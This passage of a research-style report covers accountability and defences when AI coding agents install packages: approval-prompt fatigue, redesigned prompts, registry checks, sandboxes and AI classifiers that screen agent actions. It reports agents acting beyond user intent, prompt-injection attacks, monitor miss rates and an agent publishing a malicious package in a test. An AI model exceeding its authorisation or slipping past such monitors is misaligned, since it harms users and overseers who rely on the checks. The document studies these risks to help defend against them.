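One answer is that whoever ships the code answers for all of it, including what an agent chose. This is the kernel's policy. It makes clear who is responsible, and other people can rely on the code only if someone identifiable answers for it. The developer also knows what the program is for, which a toolmaker can't know. That matters because `tabula` is a good package for someone who wants to format plain-text tables but may not suit a different purpose. And if toolmakers were held responsible for every bad package, developers would have even less reason to check.

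The argument is strongest when the developer is free to slow down, add a sandbox or write the code without an agent. Independent developers usually have that freedom, but an employee whose manager has counted on an agent's speed may not. Accountability is also a weak way to make people pay attention, at least judging by the pilots Mosier and colleagues studied.

Madeleine Clare Elish named the main objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

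Elish's idea can excuse too much. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no charges against the company. That difference in treatment supports Elish, but the driver had a brake and a clear duty to watch the road, so limited control does not fully excuse the inattention.

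Whether a developer is a crumple zone therefore depends on what they could have done to prevent the harm. A developer who saw a warning that a package was one day old and clicked through it had a much better chance to prevent the harm than one who saw only a familiar command such as `npm install`.

### Toolmakers and control over the design

A second answer is that whoever controls the tool's design should be responsible. The toolmaker decides whether a prompt shows a package's age, whether the agent runs in a sandbox and how much an allow-rule covers. The economic case for this approach comes from Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which proposed placing a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply.

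Checking packages at scale is easier for a toolmaker than for individual developers. At the lower of the two risks that Churilov's data suggest, a million suggested packages would include about 16 to 22 malicious ones. Checking each one for a minute would take people almost 16,700 hours and, if they caught half the malicious packages, stop 8 to 11. A company that built an equally good check into its tool would do the work once for all its users. The toolmaker may also be the only party that knows how often people approve dangerous commands.

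Making toolmakers share liability has drawbacks. A toolmaker that had to pay for every bad installation might block all unfamiliar packages, including good new ones, and a volunteer who maintains a free AI agent could not pay. Users can also switch safeguards off. These are stronger reasons to limit the toolmaker's liability to choices it controls, such as defaults and what a prompt displays, than to remove its liability entirely.

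### Responsibility as an organisational matter

A third answer is that the organisation using the agent is responsible. An employer sets deadlines, decides which credentials a developer's machine holds and can require a sandbox. It also gains from faster work and can insure against the losses. Existing law tends to support this answer, since employers are generally liable to outsiders for their employees' negligence at work. Some countries also protect the employee, including Germany, where courts limit what an employee owes an employer for an ordinary careless mistake.

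Equifax shows how an organisation can try to pass responsibility back down to individual employees. Its former chief executive told Congress that one individual had failed to pass on the instruction to apply the update. According to a 2018 House committee report, the company had dismissed a senior official for not forwarding an email about the flaw, although the alert had gone to more than 400 people. The committee also found much wider failures, including outdated systems and unclear lines of authority.

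Making a company responsible for checking packages can leave nobody doing it. Each developer may assume that a security team checks them, and the team may assume that the developers do. The arrangement works only when a named person has the time and authority to do the checks. It also doesn't help people who work alone, as most of the projects in the study by Bai and colleagues show.

### The sixtieth prompt

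In a hypothetical case, a developer at a company has approved 59 harmless requests from an AI agent since morning. The agent then asks to run `pip install` with a package name that fits the task. An attacker registered the name the day before, but the approval prompt shows only the command. The developer approves the request. During installation, the package steals a credential, which the attacker uses to copy the employer's customer data.

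If the person who ships the code answers for everything, the developer is at fault. The package's name was unfamiliar, a single search would have found the project's page, and the developer was free to decline the installation. But spending one minute checking each of the day's 60 prompts would have taken an hour, and attention tends to fall over a session, as it seems to have done among Anthropic's testers. The developer also lacked the information that would have given a reason to stop the installation.

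On the design view, the toolmaker is responsible for leaving the package's age, the most useful fact, out of the approval prompt, and perhaps for asking about harmless commands so often that the one important request looked like the rest. On the organisational view, the employer is responsible for letting an agent install packages on a machine with a valuable credential and no sandbox.

Legally, the employer would probably bear most of the loss, though the developer might still be the only person to lose a job. The employer's customers would pursue it first. It could recover little from the toolmaker under typical terms, and suing its own developer would rarely be worthwhile. After December 2027, a regulator could also ask what due diligence the employer had done if the package became part of a product.

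Legal responsibility would then fall roughly where the organisational view puts it, except that too little would reach the toolmaker. Most of the blame seems to belong to the employer and the toolmaker, because each could have made the sixtieth click much less dangerous beforehand. The developer is less to blame, but still shares responsibility for approving an unfamiliar name without looking, and has a separate duty to report the mistake on discovering it. Developers are less likely to report promptly if their employer dismisses people for such clicks.

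The shares depend on the facts, and one changed detail can shift them considerably:

| Changed detail | Who becomes more responsible |
|---|---|
| The developer had switched off a sandbox that the employer required | Developer |
| The prompt had warned that the package was one day old | Developer |
| The employer had refused a request for a sandbox | Employer |
| The toolmaker had evidence that its prompts failed and a tested fix that it did not release | Toolmaker |
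| The registry had received a credible report about the package and left it available | Registry |

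## Interface designs that keep a person's decision meaningful

The developer who approved the sixtieth prompt saw the command but not the package's age, which was the best reason to refuse. The tool could have shown the age, offered a second package, made the developer stop and think, or asked for approval at a better moment. Researchers have tested several such designs, but rarely for decisions about packages.

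### What makes a decision meaningful

Much of the thinking about when people really control a machine comes from debates over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that having a person in the loop is not enough for meaningful control. They set two conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

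Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. An agent fails this condition if it picks `tabula` for a PDF task because the name is common rather than because the package suits the developer's purpose. Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects. A developer who approves commands by reflex is unlikely to meet this condition.

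Neither condition requires someone to approve every action, and a well-chosen default could satisfy both. But many tools do use a person's approval as a safeguard. For a developer at an install prompt, the approval means something only if the answer to four questions is yes:

- Does the developer know what they are deciding?
- Do they have the means to judge it?
- Do they have time to judge it, and a reason to?
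- Can they still stop or reverse it?

An ordinary prompt for `pip install tabula` lets the developer refuse before the installation starts. But the developer may not realise that other packages were possible, and has little information to judge the package by and little reason to look further.

### Fatigue and protection in current tools

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reviews 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. It rates the main ways of involving people by how much each demands of them and how much protection each gives.

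| Mechanism | Systems that use it, of 21 | Burden on the person | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance, such as permitted folders | 16 | Moderate | Moderate, and weaker as people widen the limits |
| Approval of actions as they come up | 15 | High | High |
| Written rules | 14 | High | Moderate to high |

No mechanism in the survey combines a light burden with strong protection. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and the "high" rating for approvals assumes that people read the prompts. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so asking for approval more often may reduce protection as well as waste time.

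One compromise is to screen actions by risk and involve the person only in the risky ones. Claude Code's auto mode now does this, so the survey's statement that no production system does is out of date.

The survey's argument for keeping people involved is more convincing. Some requests leave out information that no model, however capable, can supply. Someone who asks for a package "to handle tables" may mean tables in PDF files or in plain text, and only they know which. The survey cites research on coding tasks in which agents that could ask for clarification succeeded up to 74% more often than agents that could not. A sensible design would have the tool look up what it can in the registry and ask the person what the package is for.

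### Better information at the moment of choice

An install prompt could show the package's description, age, maintainer, downloads and known vulnerabilities. The program that runs the agent would fetch these from the registry, so the developer could judge the package without leaving the prompt.

Some facts about a package are easier for an attacker to fake than others. Anyone can write a reassuring description, and automated downloads can inflate the download count. The publication date is harder to fake because the registry records it, but an attacker can wait a few weeks after publishing or take over an old package.

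For other commands, the useful information is what the command will do. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` could show that the script will download files, or that the agent edited it a minute ago. Salerno and colleagues found that the practitioners they studied understood their agents mainly through what they could see, such as outputs and logs, and were less sure what happened out of view. The researchers recommend making consequential actions easier to review.

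Nobody seems to have published an experiment on showing package details in an install prompt. The nearest evidence comes from GitHub, which began showing security alerts to developers in 2017 and has since added other interventions. *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub* concludes that all of them significantly improved security, but some helped far more than others. The benefit may not carry over to install prompts, because a prompt interrupts other work, while a project's maintainer can deal with an alert when there is time.

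There is also evidence that clear information isn't enough. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people supervised an agent whose prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the actions that went beyond the task.

The source of the information matters too. Many tools could easily show the agent's own reason for choosing a package, but *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) points to evidence that people treat an AI's explanation as a general sign of competence instead of examining what it says. If the agent describes `tabula` as a standard choice for PDF tables, the developer may be more likely to accept the mistake. The registry's description at least doesn't come from the model that made the error.

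These facts are easy to look up, but reading them takes a developer a few seconds each time. If every prompt included five lines of reassuring detail, developers would soon stop noticing them. It is probably better to show only the description by default and add the other facts when one of them is unusual.

### Alternatives instead of a single answer

Someone who searches for a package sees several candidates, while an agent usually proposes one. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which people saw several answers from a language model. When the answers were inconsistent, people relied on the model less and understood the material better.

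For packages, the comparison could be very short. If a prompt shows `tabula` and `tabula-py` with a one-line description of each, the developer can see that only one description mentions PDF files, even without suspecting an error. The options should also include "No new package", because a tool that offers only packages can't prompt anyone to ask whether the project needs one.

A list helps only if it contains a good option. Alternatives from the same model may share the same mistake. Using a different model may not help much either, since all five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names. Candidates from a registry search, or from packages the project already uses, would be more independent. Comparing several packages takes longer than approving one, and a developer who knows none of them may take the first.

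### Warnings and security instructions

An interface can warn people directly that a suggestion is unsafe. Bappy and colleagues cite an experiment on warnings by Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*. The experimenters asked 76 freelance developers, in four groups, to write code that stores passwords. Three groups had an imitation of ChatGPT that the experimenters had rigged to recommend MD5, an old method that makes stolen passwords easy to crack.

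The researchers tried security prompts, warnings about the insecure suggestion and published guidelines on password storage. These made the developers more aware of security, but 32% of those warned about the insecure suggestion still accepted weak code, mistakenly believing it was secure. If the groups were equal in size, each had 19 members and 32% means six people, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 54%.

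This was an easy test for a warning in one respect, because the assistant's advice was bad. But a warning about unfamiliar packages would be a false alarm nearly every time.

Explicitly asking developers for security can work, even though Skitka's "Verify" reminder failed. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) gave a similar password task to 80 freelancers. Some received no special instructions, some had to use an AI tool, some had to store the password securely, and some had to do both. The security instruction significantly improved the results, and having to use AI did not weaken its effect. Unlike Skitka's reminder to doubt the machine, this instruction made security part of the job.

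Their smaller study of 21 students shows why that might matter. ChatGPT's answer to one student, who had no security instruction, included a suitable way of protecting passwords. The student used everything in the answer except that, and said in the interview that they would have stored the password securely if the task had come from a company. The student had the information and the means to act on it, but no reason to. A manager can give a reason in one sentence, such as "new packages must be maintained and fit the purpose", but also has to allow time for the work.

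A tool that makes every package harder to install may leave developers with home-made code that is worse than the package. In the same study, several students tried to import a library for secure password storage, ran into errors and asked the AI for something that needed no setup. One told ChatGPT that they could not add libraries, and it suggested code without a salt, the random data that makes stolen passwords harder to crack. That student's solution tied for the lowest score among those with any protection.

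### Steps that make people think first

A tool can also withhold the AI's answer, or wait to act on it, until the person has thought about the decision. Psychologists call such a step a cognitive forcing function. Examples include surgical checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea on 199 people recruited online. Each person looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after clicking for it, making their own decision, or waiting 30 seconds.

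| Average result | Suggestion shown at once | With a forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient to remove | 64% | 48% | – |
| Removed the right ingredient although the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Made the best replacement, over all questions | 35% | 33% | 17% |

The forcing steps reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but on questions where the AI was wrong, people using it still did much worse than people without AI. Overall performance did not improve, so either the gain on those questions was too small to affect the total, or people offset it by doubting good suggestions. The three steps worked about equally well, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited most. People found the steps more complex and tended to like the systems less when they had to think harder.

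The effect doesn't appear in every kind of work. Relying less on an AI helps only if a person has a better alternative. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people had to read a conversation and a document and write a correct reply. Those who wrote their own reply before seeing the AI's used less of its text, but the forcing steps did not reduce the damage that the AI's invented statements did to the answers.

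For packages, a forcing step might ask the developer to say what the package should do before showing its description, or which package they would have chosen. Nobody seems to have tried this. A 30-second wait would be hard to justify for every package, because even on the pessimistic estimate from Churilov's data, a check is worth only slightly more time than that. It would be easier to justify when a package is both new to the project and only a few days old. Even then, the developer should be shown information during the wait, such as who owns the package, which its name doesn't reveal.

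### Approving a plan instead of each action

Many agents can write a plan before they start, and the developer approves the whole plan at once. This replaces dozens of small interruptions with one decision, made while the developer is still thinking about the task.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that reviewing plans catches unsafe packages, because users may be objecting to something else. If ten of every 1,000 plans included an unsafe package, and users rejected 390 plans for reasons unrelated to packages, they would reject about four of the ten unsafe plans by chance. The agent would then correct whatever the user had complained about, and the revised plan would probably still include the unsafe package.

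The plan may also omit package names, and the agent may depart from the plan after the developer approves it. If `tabula` doesn't work, the agent will try something else that the developer has never seen. To find out whether plan review helps, researchers would have to plant unsafe packages in plans and count how many people object to them.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this, using writing tasks instead of code. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no extra questions.

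The group given questions about assumptions missed the fewest errors, but the difference was significant only compared with the "what if" group, which missed the most. No group did significantly better than people who had no extra questions. The paper's summary nevertheless presents the questions about assumptions as the most effective way to reduce over-reliance.

In the adjusted analysis, the assumptions group had significantly lower odds of a correct judgement than the group without questions. This analysis also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, although the simple averages show them doing worse. One possible explanation is that the researchers accidentally swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in this analysis. If so, it would support the questions about assumptions. As published, the results don't settle whether those questions help. Participants' opinions don't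 settle it either, since they rated the "what if" questions as more helpful.

A plan would protect a developer better if it listed every new package with its version and purpose, and if the program running the agent enforced the list. The agent could then install the approved packages without asking, but would have to ask before installing any others. The developer would see all the packages together, which makes duplicates and unusual packages easier to spot. This design is untested, and it would reduce flexibility somewhat because agents often discover what they need only while working.

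### Checkpoints within a task

An agent can also pause partway through a task. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people work with agents on tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said of having to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself." When something had gone wrong, people usually noticed the error, traced it back through the agent's steps, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it.

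The researchers then built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected time for the whole task. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with these checkpoints than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

A simplified version of the calculation (not the researchers' own model) shows what determines the spacing. Suppose that a check takes c seconds, an agent's step takes t seconds, and each step goes wrong with a small probability p. With a check every k steps, checking costs c/k seconds per step. An error happens on average halfway through a stretch, so the agent has to redo about k/2 steps, which costs p × t × k/2 seconds per step. The total is lowest when

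k = √(2c / (p × t))

If a check takes 10 seconds and a step takes 20, an agent that errs in 5% of its steps should pause for a check about every four or five steps, and one that errs in 0.1% should pause about every 32. Zhou and colleagues wrote when agents completed only about 30% of some multi-step tests, so the best interval between checks is probably much longer for current agents.

These results also show little about security, because the formula counts an error as time lost in redoing the work, and redoing the work can't recover a stolen password. If the developer can't reverse an action, the pause has to come before it, even if the time-saving schedule would put the pause elsewhere. For packages, the natural moment is just before the agent installs anything new. Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference, and compared their checkpoints only with a check at the end, so it is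 unknown whether people would catch more bad packages at such a pause than at an ordinary prompt.

### Rules that users write in advance

People could in principle use rules to settle the question before the work starts, when nobody is in a hurry. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went too far, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge.

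One group approved every action. In the second, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the rest to the person. The third group wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Approved every action | Model filtered first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
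| Overreaching actions approved, when the person saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions, but only their difference from the group asked to approve every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The comparison with the model also needs care because the model passed all seven overreaching actions to the person. The 53.9% therefore describes how people decided after a model had removed some of the routine prompts, not how well a model blocks actions by itself.

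People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the rules left the decision still to be made. No necessary action involved private data, so "never" would have been the ideal choice for it, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

The reason this group approved so much more at the prompts is less clear. Some of the difference arises because people who had chosen "never" received no prompt. But that can't explain all of it, since the group also blocked fewer actions overall. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor measure of protection.

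Developers might do better than these participants because they can write narrower rules and because a malicious package is more serious than an airport lounge. The lesson about "ask" probably still applies. A developer who writes "never install a package published in the past week" has already made a decision, whereas "ask before installing packages" only adds prompts.

Someone or something also has to work out which commands a rule covers. Yan built a separate system in which a language model sorted tools into categories based on their descriptions. In a simulation, "never" rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and blocked 4% that they should have let through. A rule about a package's age avoids this problem because a program can check it without interpreting anything.

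Yan suggests that a tool could turn repeated approvals into a narrower rule for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only show that the person is tired. A tool can take both points into account by showing what the new rule would have allowed in the past and by not proposing it at the end of a long session.

### Undo and logs

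A tool has less need to ask before taking an action that the developer can reverse. For such actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo, but has not tested this. Salerno and colleagues want tools to make it clearer which actions people can reverse. That would help with packages, where an "undo" option can easily mislead developers because it restores the project but can't reverse what the package's code has already done.

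How long a developer has to undo an installation depends on when the package's code first runs. With npm, that code may now not run until the agent runs the tests, so an undo button would work much better if the agent waited for the developer's decision before loading a new package.

Developers also need a way to narrow permissions they have already granted, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found only two systems with any support for this. A monthly list of saved allow-rules, showing when each was last used, would make old ones easy to delete.

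A log shows what happened and who decided it, though it prevents nothing by itself. A useful entry for a package would record the version, the person or rule that allowed it, and the information on the screen at the time. Without that information, an employer investigating a theft can see that a developer clicked "yes" but not whether the developer had any reason to click "no". Logs are easy to keep but take a lot of effort to read, so developers are more likely to notice a short list of new packages at the top of the changes they already review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, people who inspected changes line by line also looked more closely at some prompts.

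### One install prompt, before and after

A typical prompt for the PDF task looks something like this:

```
Run this command?
  pip install tabula

[Yes]  [Yes, and don't ask again for pip install]  [No]
```

A redesigned version could look like this:

```
Add a new package to this project?

  Your task:       extract tables from PDF files
  Agent's choice:  tabula - formats plain-text tables
                   Last release: November 2012
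  Alternative:     tabula-py - reads tables from PDF files

Installing a package may run its code, which can read your files. Removing the package later doesn't undo what its code has done.

[Use tabula-py]  [Use tabula]  [No new package]  [Change the approach]
```

For the hostile package in the sixtieth prompt, the line about the last release would show that the package first appeared yesterday. The program that runs the agent would fill in the facts from the registry, so that a model could not invent them. Packages that the project already uses would install without a prompt, which keeps the new prompt rare. There is no button for approving all future packages, and "Change the approach" lets the developer reject more than the one command, as Salerno and colleagues recommend.

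| Part of the new prompt | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Description beside the task | Untested for packages. Clear descriptions alone did not stop Yan's participants from approving many overreaching actions |
| Age or last release | Untested in a prompt. GitHub's security alerts helped in a different setting |
| Alternative package | Untested for packages. Seeing several model answers reduced over-reliance in the experiment by Lee and colleagues |
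| A choice with no plain "yes" | Untested. Other steps that make people think had mixed results |
| Statement of what undo can't do | Untested, though Salerno and colleagues recommend making reversibility clearer |
| Fewer prompts | Untested for packages. Fewer prompts did not make Yan's participants stricter |

Researchers could test the whole prompt fairly cheaply by giving developers a day of realistic tasks, planting one wrong or hostile package, and comparing the two versions. About 100 people per version would be enough to detect a rise in refusals from 14%, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, to 30%. The researchers would also have to count how often people refuse good packages and how often they give up and write the code themselves.

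Even a successful redesign would miss attacks like the one on axios, where the package was familiar and the danger came from a dependency. The prompt could also list indirect dependencies, but the developer would again be approving more than anyone has time to read.

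## Automatic checks and the decisions they leave to people

A program can block some bad packages without a developer having to read anything. It can refuse a name that doesn't exist, a release that is too new or a file that has changed, and repetition doesn't make it less reliable. But each check catches only some kinds of bad choice, and a person still has to decide how strict it should be.

### Looking a name up in the registry

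The simplest check is whether the package exists. A program collects the names in an AI's install commands and import lines, removes the modules that come with the language, and looks up the rest in the package registry. If the registry returns a 404 ("not found") error, the program flags the name.

This lookup makes two kinds of error. It passes any name that exists, including `tabula` for a PDF task and an invented name that an attacker has registered. It also flags correct code when a module's import name differs from its package name. For example, `import cv2` correctly loads an image library that developers install as `opencv-python`. Correct imports of `@ember/service` fail the lookup too, because that module comes inside Ember's main package.

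False alarms of this kind are common. In earlier versions of Churilov's study, 10–14% of each model's flagged mentions (144–207) were correct imports. On everyday tasks, false alarms may be the only alarms. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, collected 1,134 answers from six models to ordinary Python tasks. Only `dateutil` and `cv2` failed the lookup, and both are correct import names. The tasks mostly involved well-known libraries, which may be why the models invented nothing.

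A list that matches import names to packages removes many false alarms, but someone has to compile it. Hillah and colleagues used one with only 15 entries. Churilov used a much longer list, but sensibly did not apply it to any name that a model had ever given in an install command, because an installer fetches whatever package has exactly that name. For example, `pip install cv2` is a mistake even though `import cv2` is correct.

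### Adding a check of the package's record

To catch bad package names that are registered, a second check can examine what the registry records about the package. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a detector that uses both checks. If PyPI has no package with the name, the detector flags the name unless it is on a list of 24 import names. If the package exists, a classifier scores it on ten features, such as its number of maintainers and whether it links to a GitHub page. When the detector flags a name, the model that suggested it tries again, and a larger model takes over after repeated failures.

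The test used 300 Python requests and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. More than a third of the requests were designed to make the model invent package names. The first attempt produced code with no flagged package for 186 requests, retries added 28 and a larger model added 14, for a total of 228, or 76%. The larger model added so few partly because it came from the same family and often invented the same names. A "clean" result means only that the detector accepted every name, not that anyone confirmed the packages were suitable.

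Of the 179 flags, 90 were for names already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu conclude that a PyPI lookup alone would have missed half of the hallucinations, but that share is probably too high. Of the 90 flags, 36 were for `pil`, the import name of the image library Pillow, and another 18 were for the import names of other well-known packages, including four for `tabula`. The counts combine import lines with install commands, so many of these 54 flags may have been for correct code. If all of them were, registered names would make up 36 of the remaining 125 flags, or 29%.

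The study also reports that the small model ran out of attempts on 79% of requests in the first version and 28.7% in the last. Most of that improvement came from removing false alarms. The first version had treated words such as "github" in ordinary English sentences as packages. The two versions also ran on sets of requests that only partly overlapped.

Two of the classifier's ten features, the number of maintainers and the GitHub link, supplied 82% of its signal, and a one-line rule that flagged any package missing either did about as well. The test included only 2 to 12 invented names per model, too few to judge accuracy with much confidence. PyPI rarely makes the number of maintainers public, so the classifier may flag small but legitimate projects. Raj and Sahu expect it to treat good new packages as suspicious for months.

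Hillah and colleagues are more cautious about what such a flag means. Their rules flag packages published in the previous 180 days that have only one release, no named author or almost no description. Of 600 answers to requests for obscure or made-up libraries, the rules flagged ten that the lookup had passed. All ten involved the same two packages, which the requests had named. A public malware database listed neither package, and both may well be legitimate.

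The detector therefore reported a 30% probability that each package was bad, which is a reason for someone to look at it but not to block it. The 30% began as the researchers' own estimate, and reviews are supposed to correct it:

probability = (3 + b) / (10 + n)

where n is the number of flagged packages that people have reviewed and b is the number that proved to be bad. After 20 reviews that found nothing wrong, the probability would fall to 10% (the paper says about 13%, which doesn't match its formula). If nobody does the reviews, it stays at 30%.

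### Approved lists, waiting periods and lockfiles

An approved-package list changes the installer's default, so it accepts only packages that someone has approved. A company can enforce the list by running its own registry that contains only approved packages. This keeps out new malicious packages and packages with invented names. It would also have stopped some agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests from installing packages from an unfamiliar source.

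However, a list of approved packages doesn't record what each package was approved for. If one team has approved `tabula` to format plain-text tables, another team's agent can still install it for PDFs. Lists also go out of date as maintainers rename or abandon packages.

A waiting period makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age, such as seven days. A seven-day wait would have blocked the day-old package in the sixtieth-prompt example. Even a one-day wait would have blocked the malicious package that Claude published during Anthropic's test, because that package was on PyPI for about an hour.

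Waiting to install a new release protects a team only if other people examine the release in the meantime, as the security company was doing when its scanner installed Claude's package. But a team that waits seven days for every release will leave a known flaw open for a week after the fix appears, unless someone grants an exception.

Lockfiles with hashes make the installer use the exact packages someone has already chosen, whether the choice was good or bad. The installer won't move to a hijacked new release, such as the axios one, until somebody updates the lockfile. A pin works only if the tool enforces it. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* (September 2026) reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not verify that they had installed the plugin version the marketplace had pinned.

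### Vulnerability scanners and sandboxes

A vulnerability scanner checks packages and versions against a database of published flaws. This makes it useful for catching outdated versions chosen by agents. Singla and colleagues found that a patched version was already available for most of the agents' vulnerable choices.

Scanners differ in how much they depend on the developer. With the tool GitHub (2026) announced in May, an agent checks its dependencies only when someone asks it to, so a developer who never thinks of security gets no benefit. A month later, GitHub extended an automatic check to Claude and Codex agents that work in GitHub repositories (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). This check compares every new dependency with GitHub's advisory database, and the agent tries to fix any problem before finalising the pull request. By then the agent may already have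 run the package, so the check mainly protects the product. Scanners also can't flag a malicious package that nobody has reported.

A sandbox can protect a developer's passwords even if every other check has failed, because it doesn't have to identify the bad package. But the package remains in the project and may later run somewhere without a sandbox, such as the company's servers.

Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Installing a package normally requires network access. Microsoft's VS Code documentation, *Manage approvals and permissions*, warns that the code editor's sandbox doesn't cover every tool.

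The table shows how these checks would deal with four of the problems described so far.

| Check | `tabula` for a PDF task | Hostile package published yesterday | Old version with a known flaw | Hijacked release of a familiar package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry lookup | Passes it | Passes it | Passes it | Passes it |
| Check of the package's record | May flag it | Probably flags it | Passes it | Probably passes it |
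| Approved list | Stops it, unless someone approved it for another use | Stops it | Stops it only if the list covers versions | Stops it only if the list covers versions |
| Waiting period | Passes it | Stops it until the period ends | Passes it | Stops it until the period ends |
| Lockfile with hashes | Preserves the choice | Preserves the choice | Preserves the choice | Stops it until someone updates |
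| Vulnerability scanner | Passes it | Flags it only after someone reports it | Flags it | Flags it only after someone reports it |
| Sandbox | Allows it | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

A waiting period, a lockfile and a scanner together cover the last three columns fairly well, without requiring a developer's attention during installation. No check in the table reliably stops the problem in the first column, because whether `tabula` is the right package depends on what the developer wants.

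### AI classifiers that screen actions

An AI classifier can at least take the developer's request into account. Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three groups. It allows harmless actions, such as reading files, and actions covered by the user's narrow allow-rules. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because version control can usually undo them. A classifier checks everything else, including most terminal commands.

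The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow a dangerous action. It also doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools. It assesses what the action would really do and whether the user authorised it. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks only what the first blocked.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Anthropic says Claude Code returns to ordinary permission prompts, which let the user decide, only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, though the agent may choose to ask earlier. If the agent is running without an interactive session, nobody can answer a prompt, so the program stops.

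OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second agent reviews only the actions that need to leave the sandbox. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer the other 720. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and rejected seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

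| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff | 0.9% of sampled requests to leave the sandbox that OpenAI's users had approved |
| Actions beyond what the user wanted, missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| Other dangerous actions missed | 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 0.7% of artificial cases in which hidden instructions misled the agent |
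| Returns control after | 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within a turn |

These rates don't show which product is safer, because each company built its own tests. Anthropic's 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. OpenAI's 0.9% depends on what users had approved, and some may have approved by reflex.

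An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs put the two products through the same tests, which used hidden instructions to try to get agents to take harmful actions. Auto-review reduced the share of successful attacks on one OpenAI model from 19.03% to 5.83%. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded without it, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

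According to GitHub, its version, called assisted permissions, uses a model to approve requests it classifies as safe and asks the user about the rest, instead of telling the agent to try something else. This keeps the user more involved but brings back some of the approval prompts. GitHub does not appear to have published error rates for the feature, and Microsoft warns that it can make mistakes and does not replace the user's judgement.

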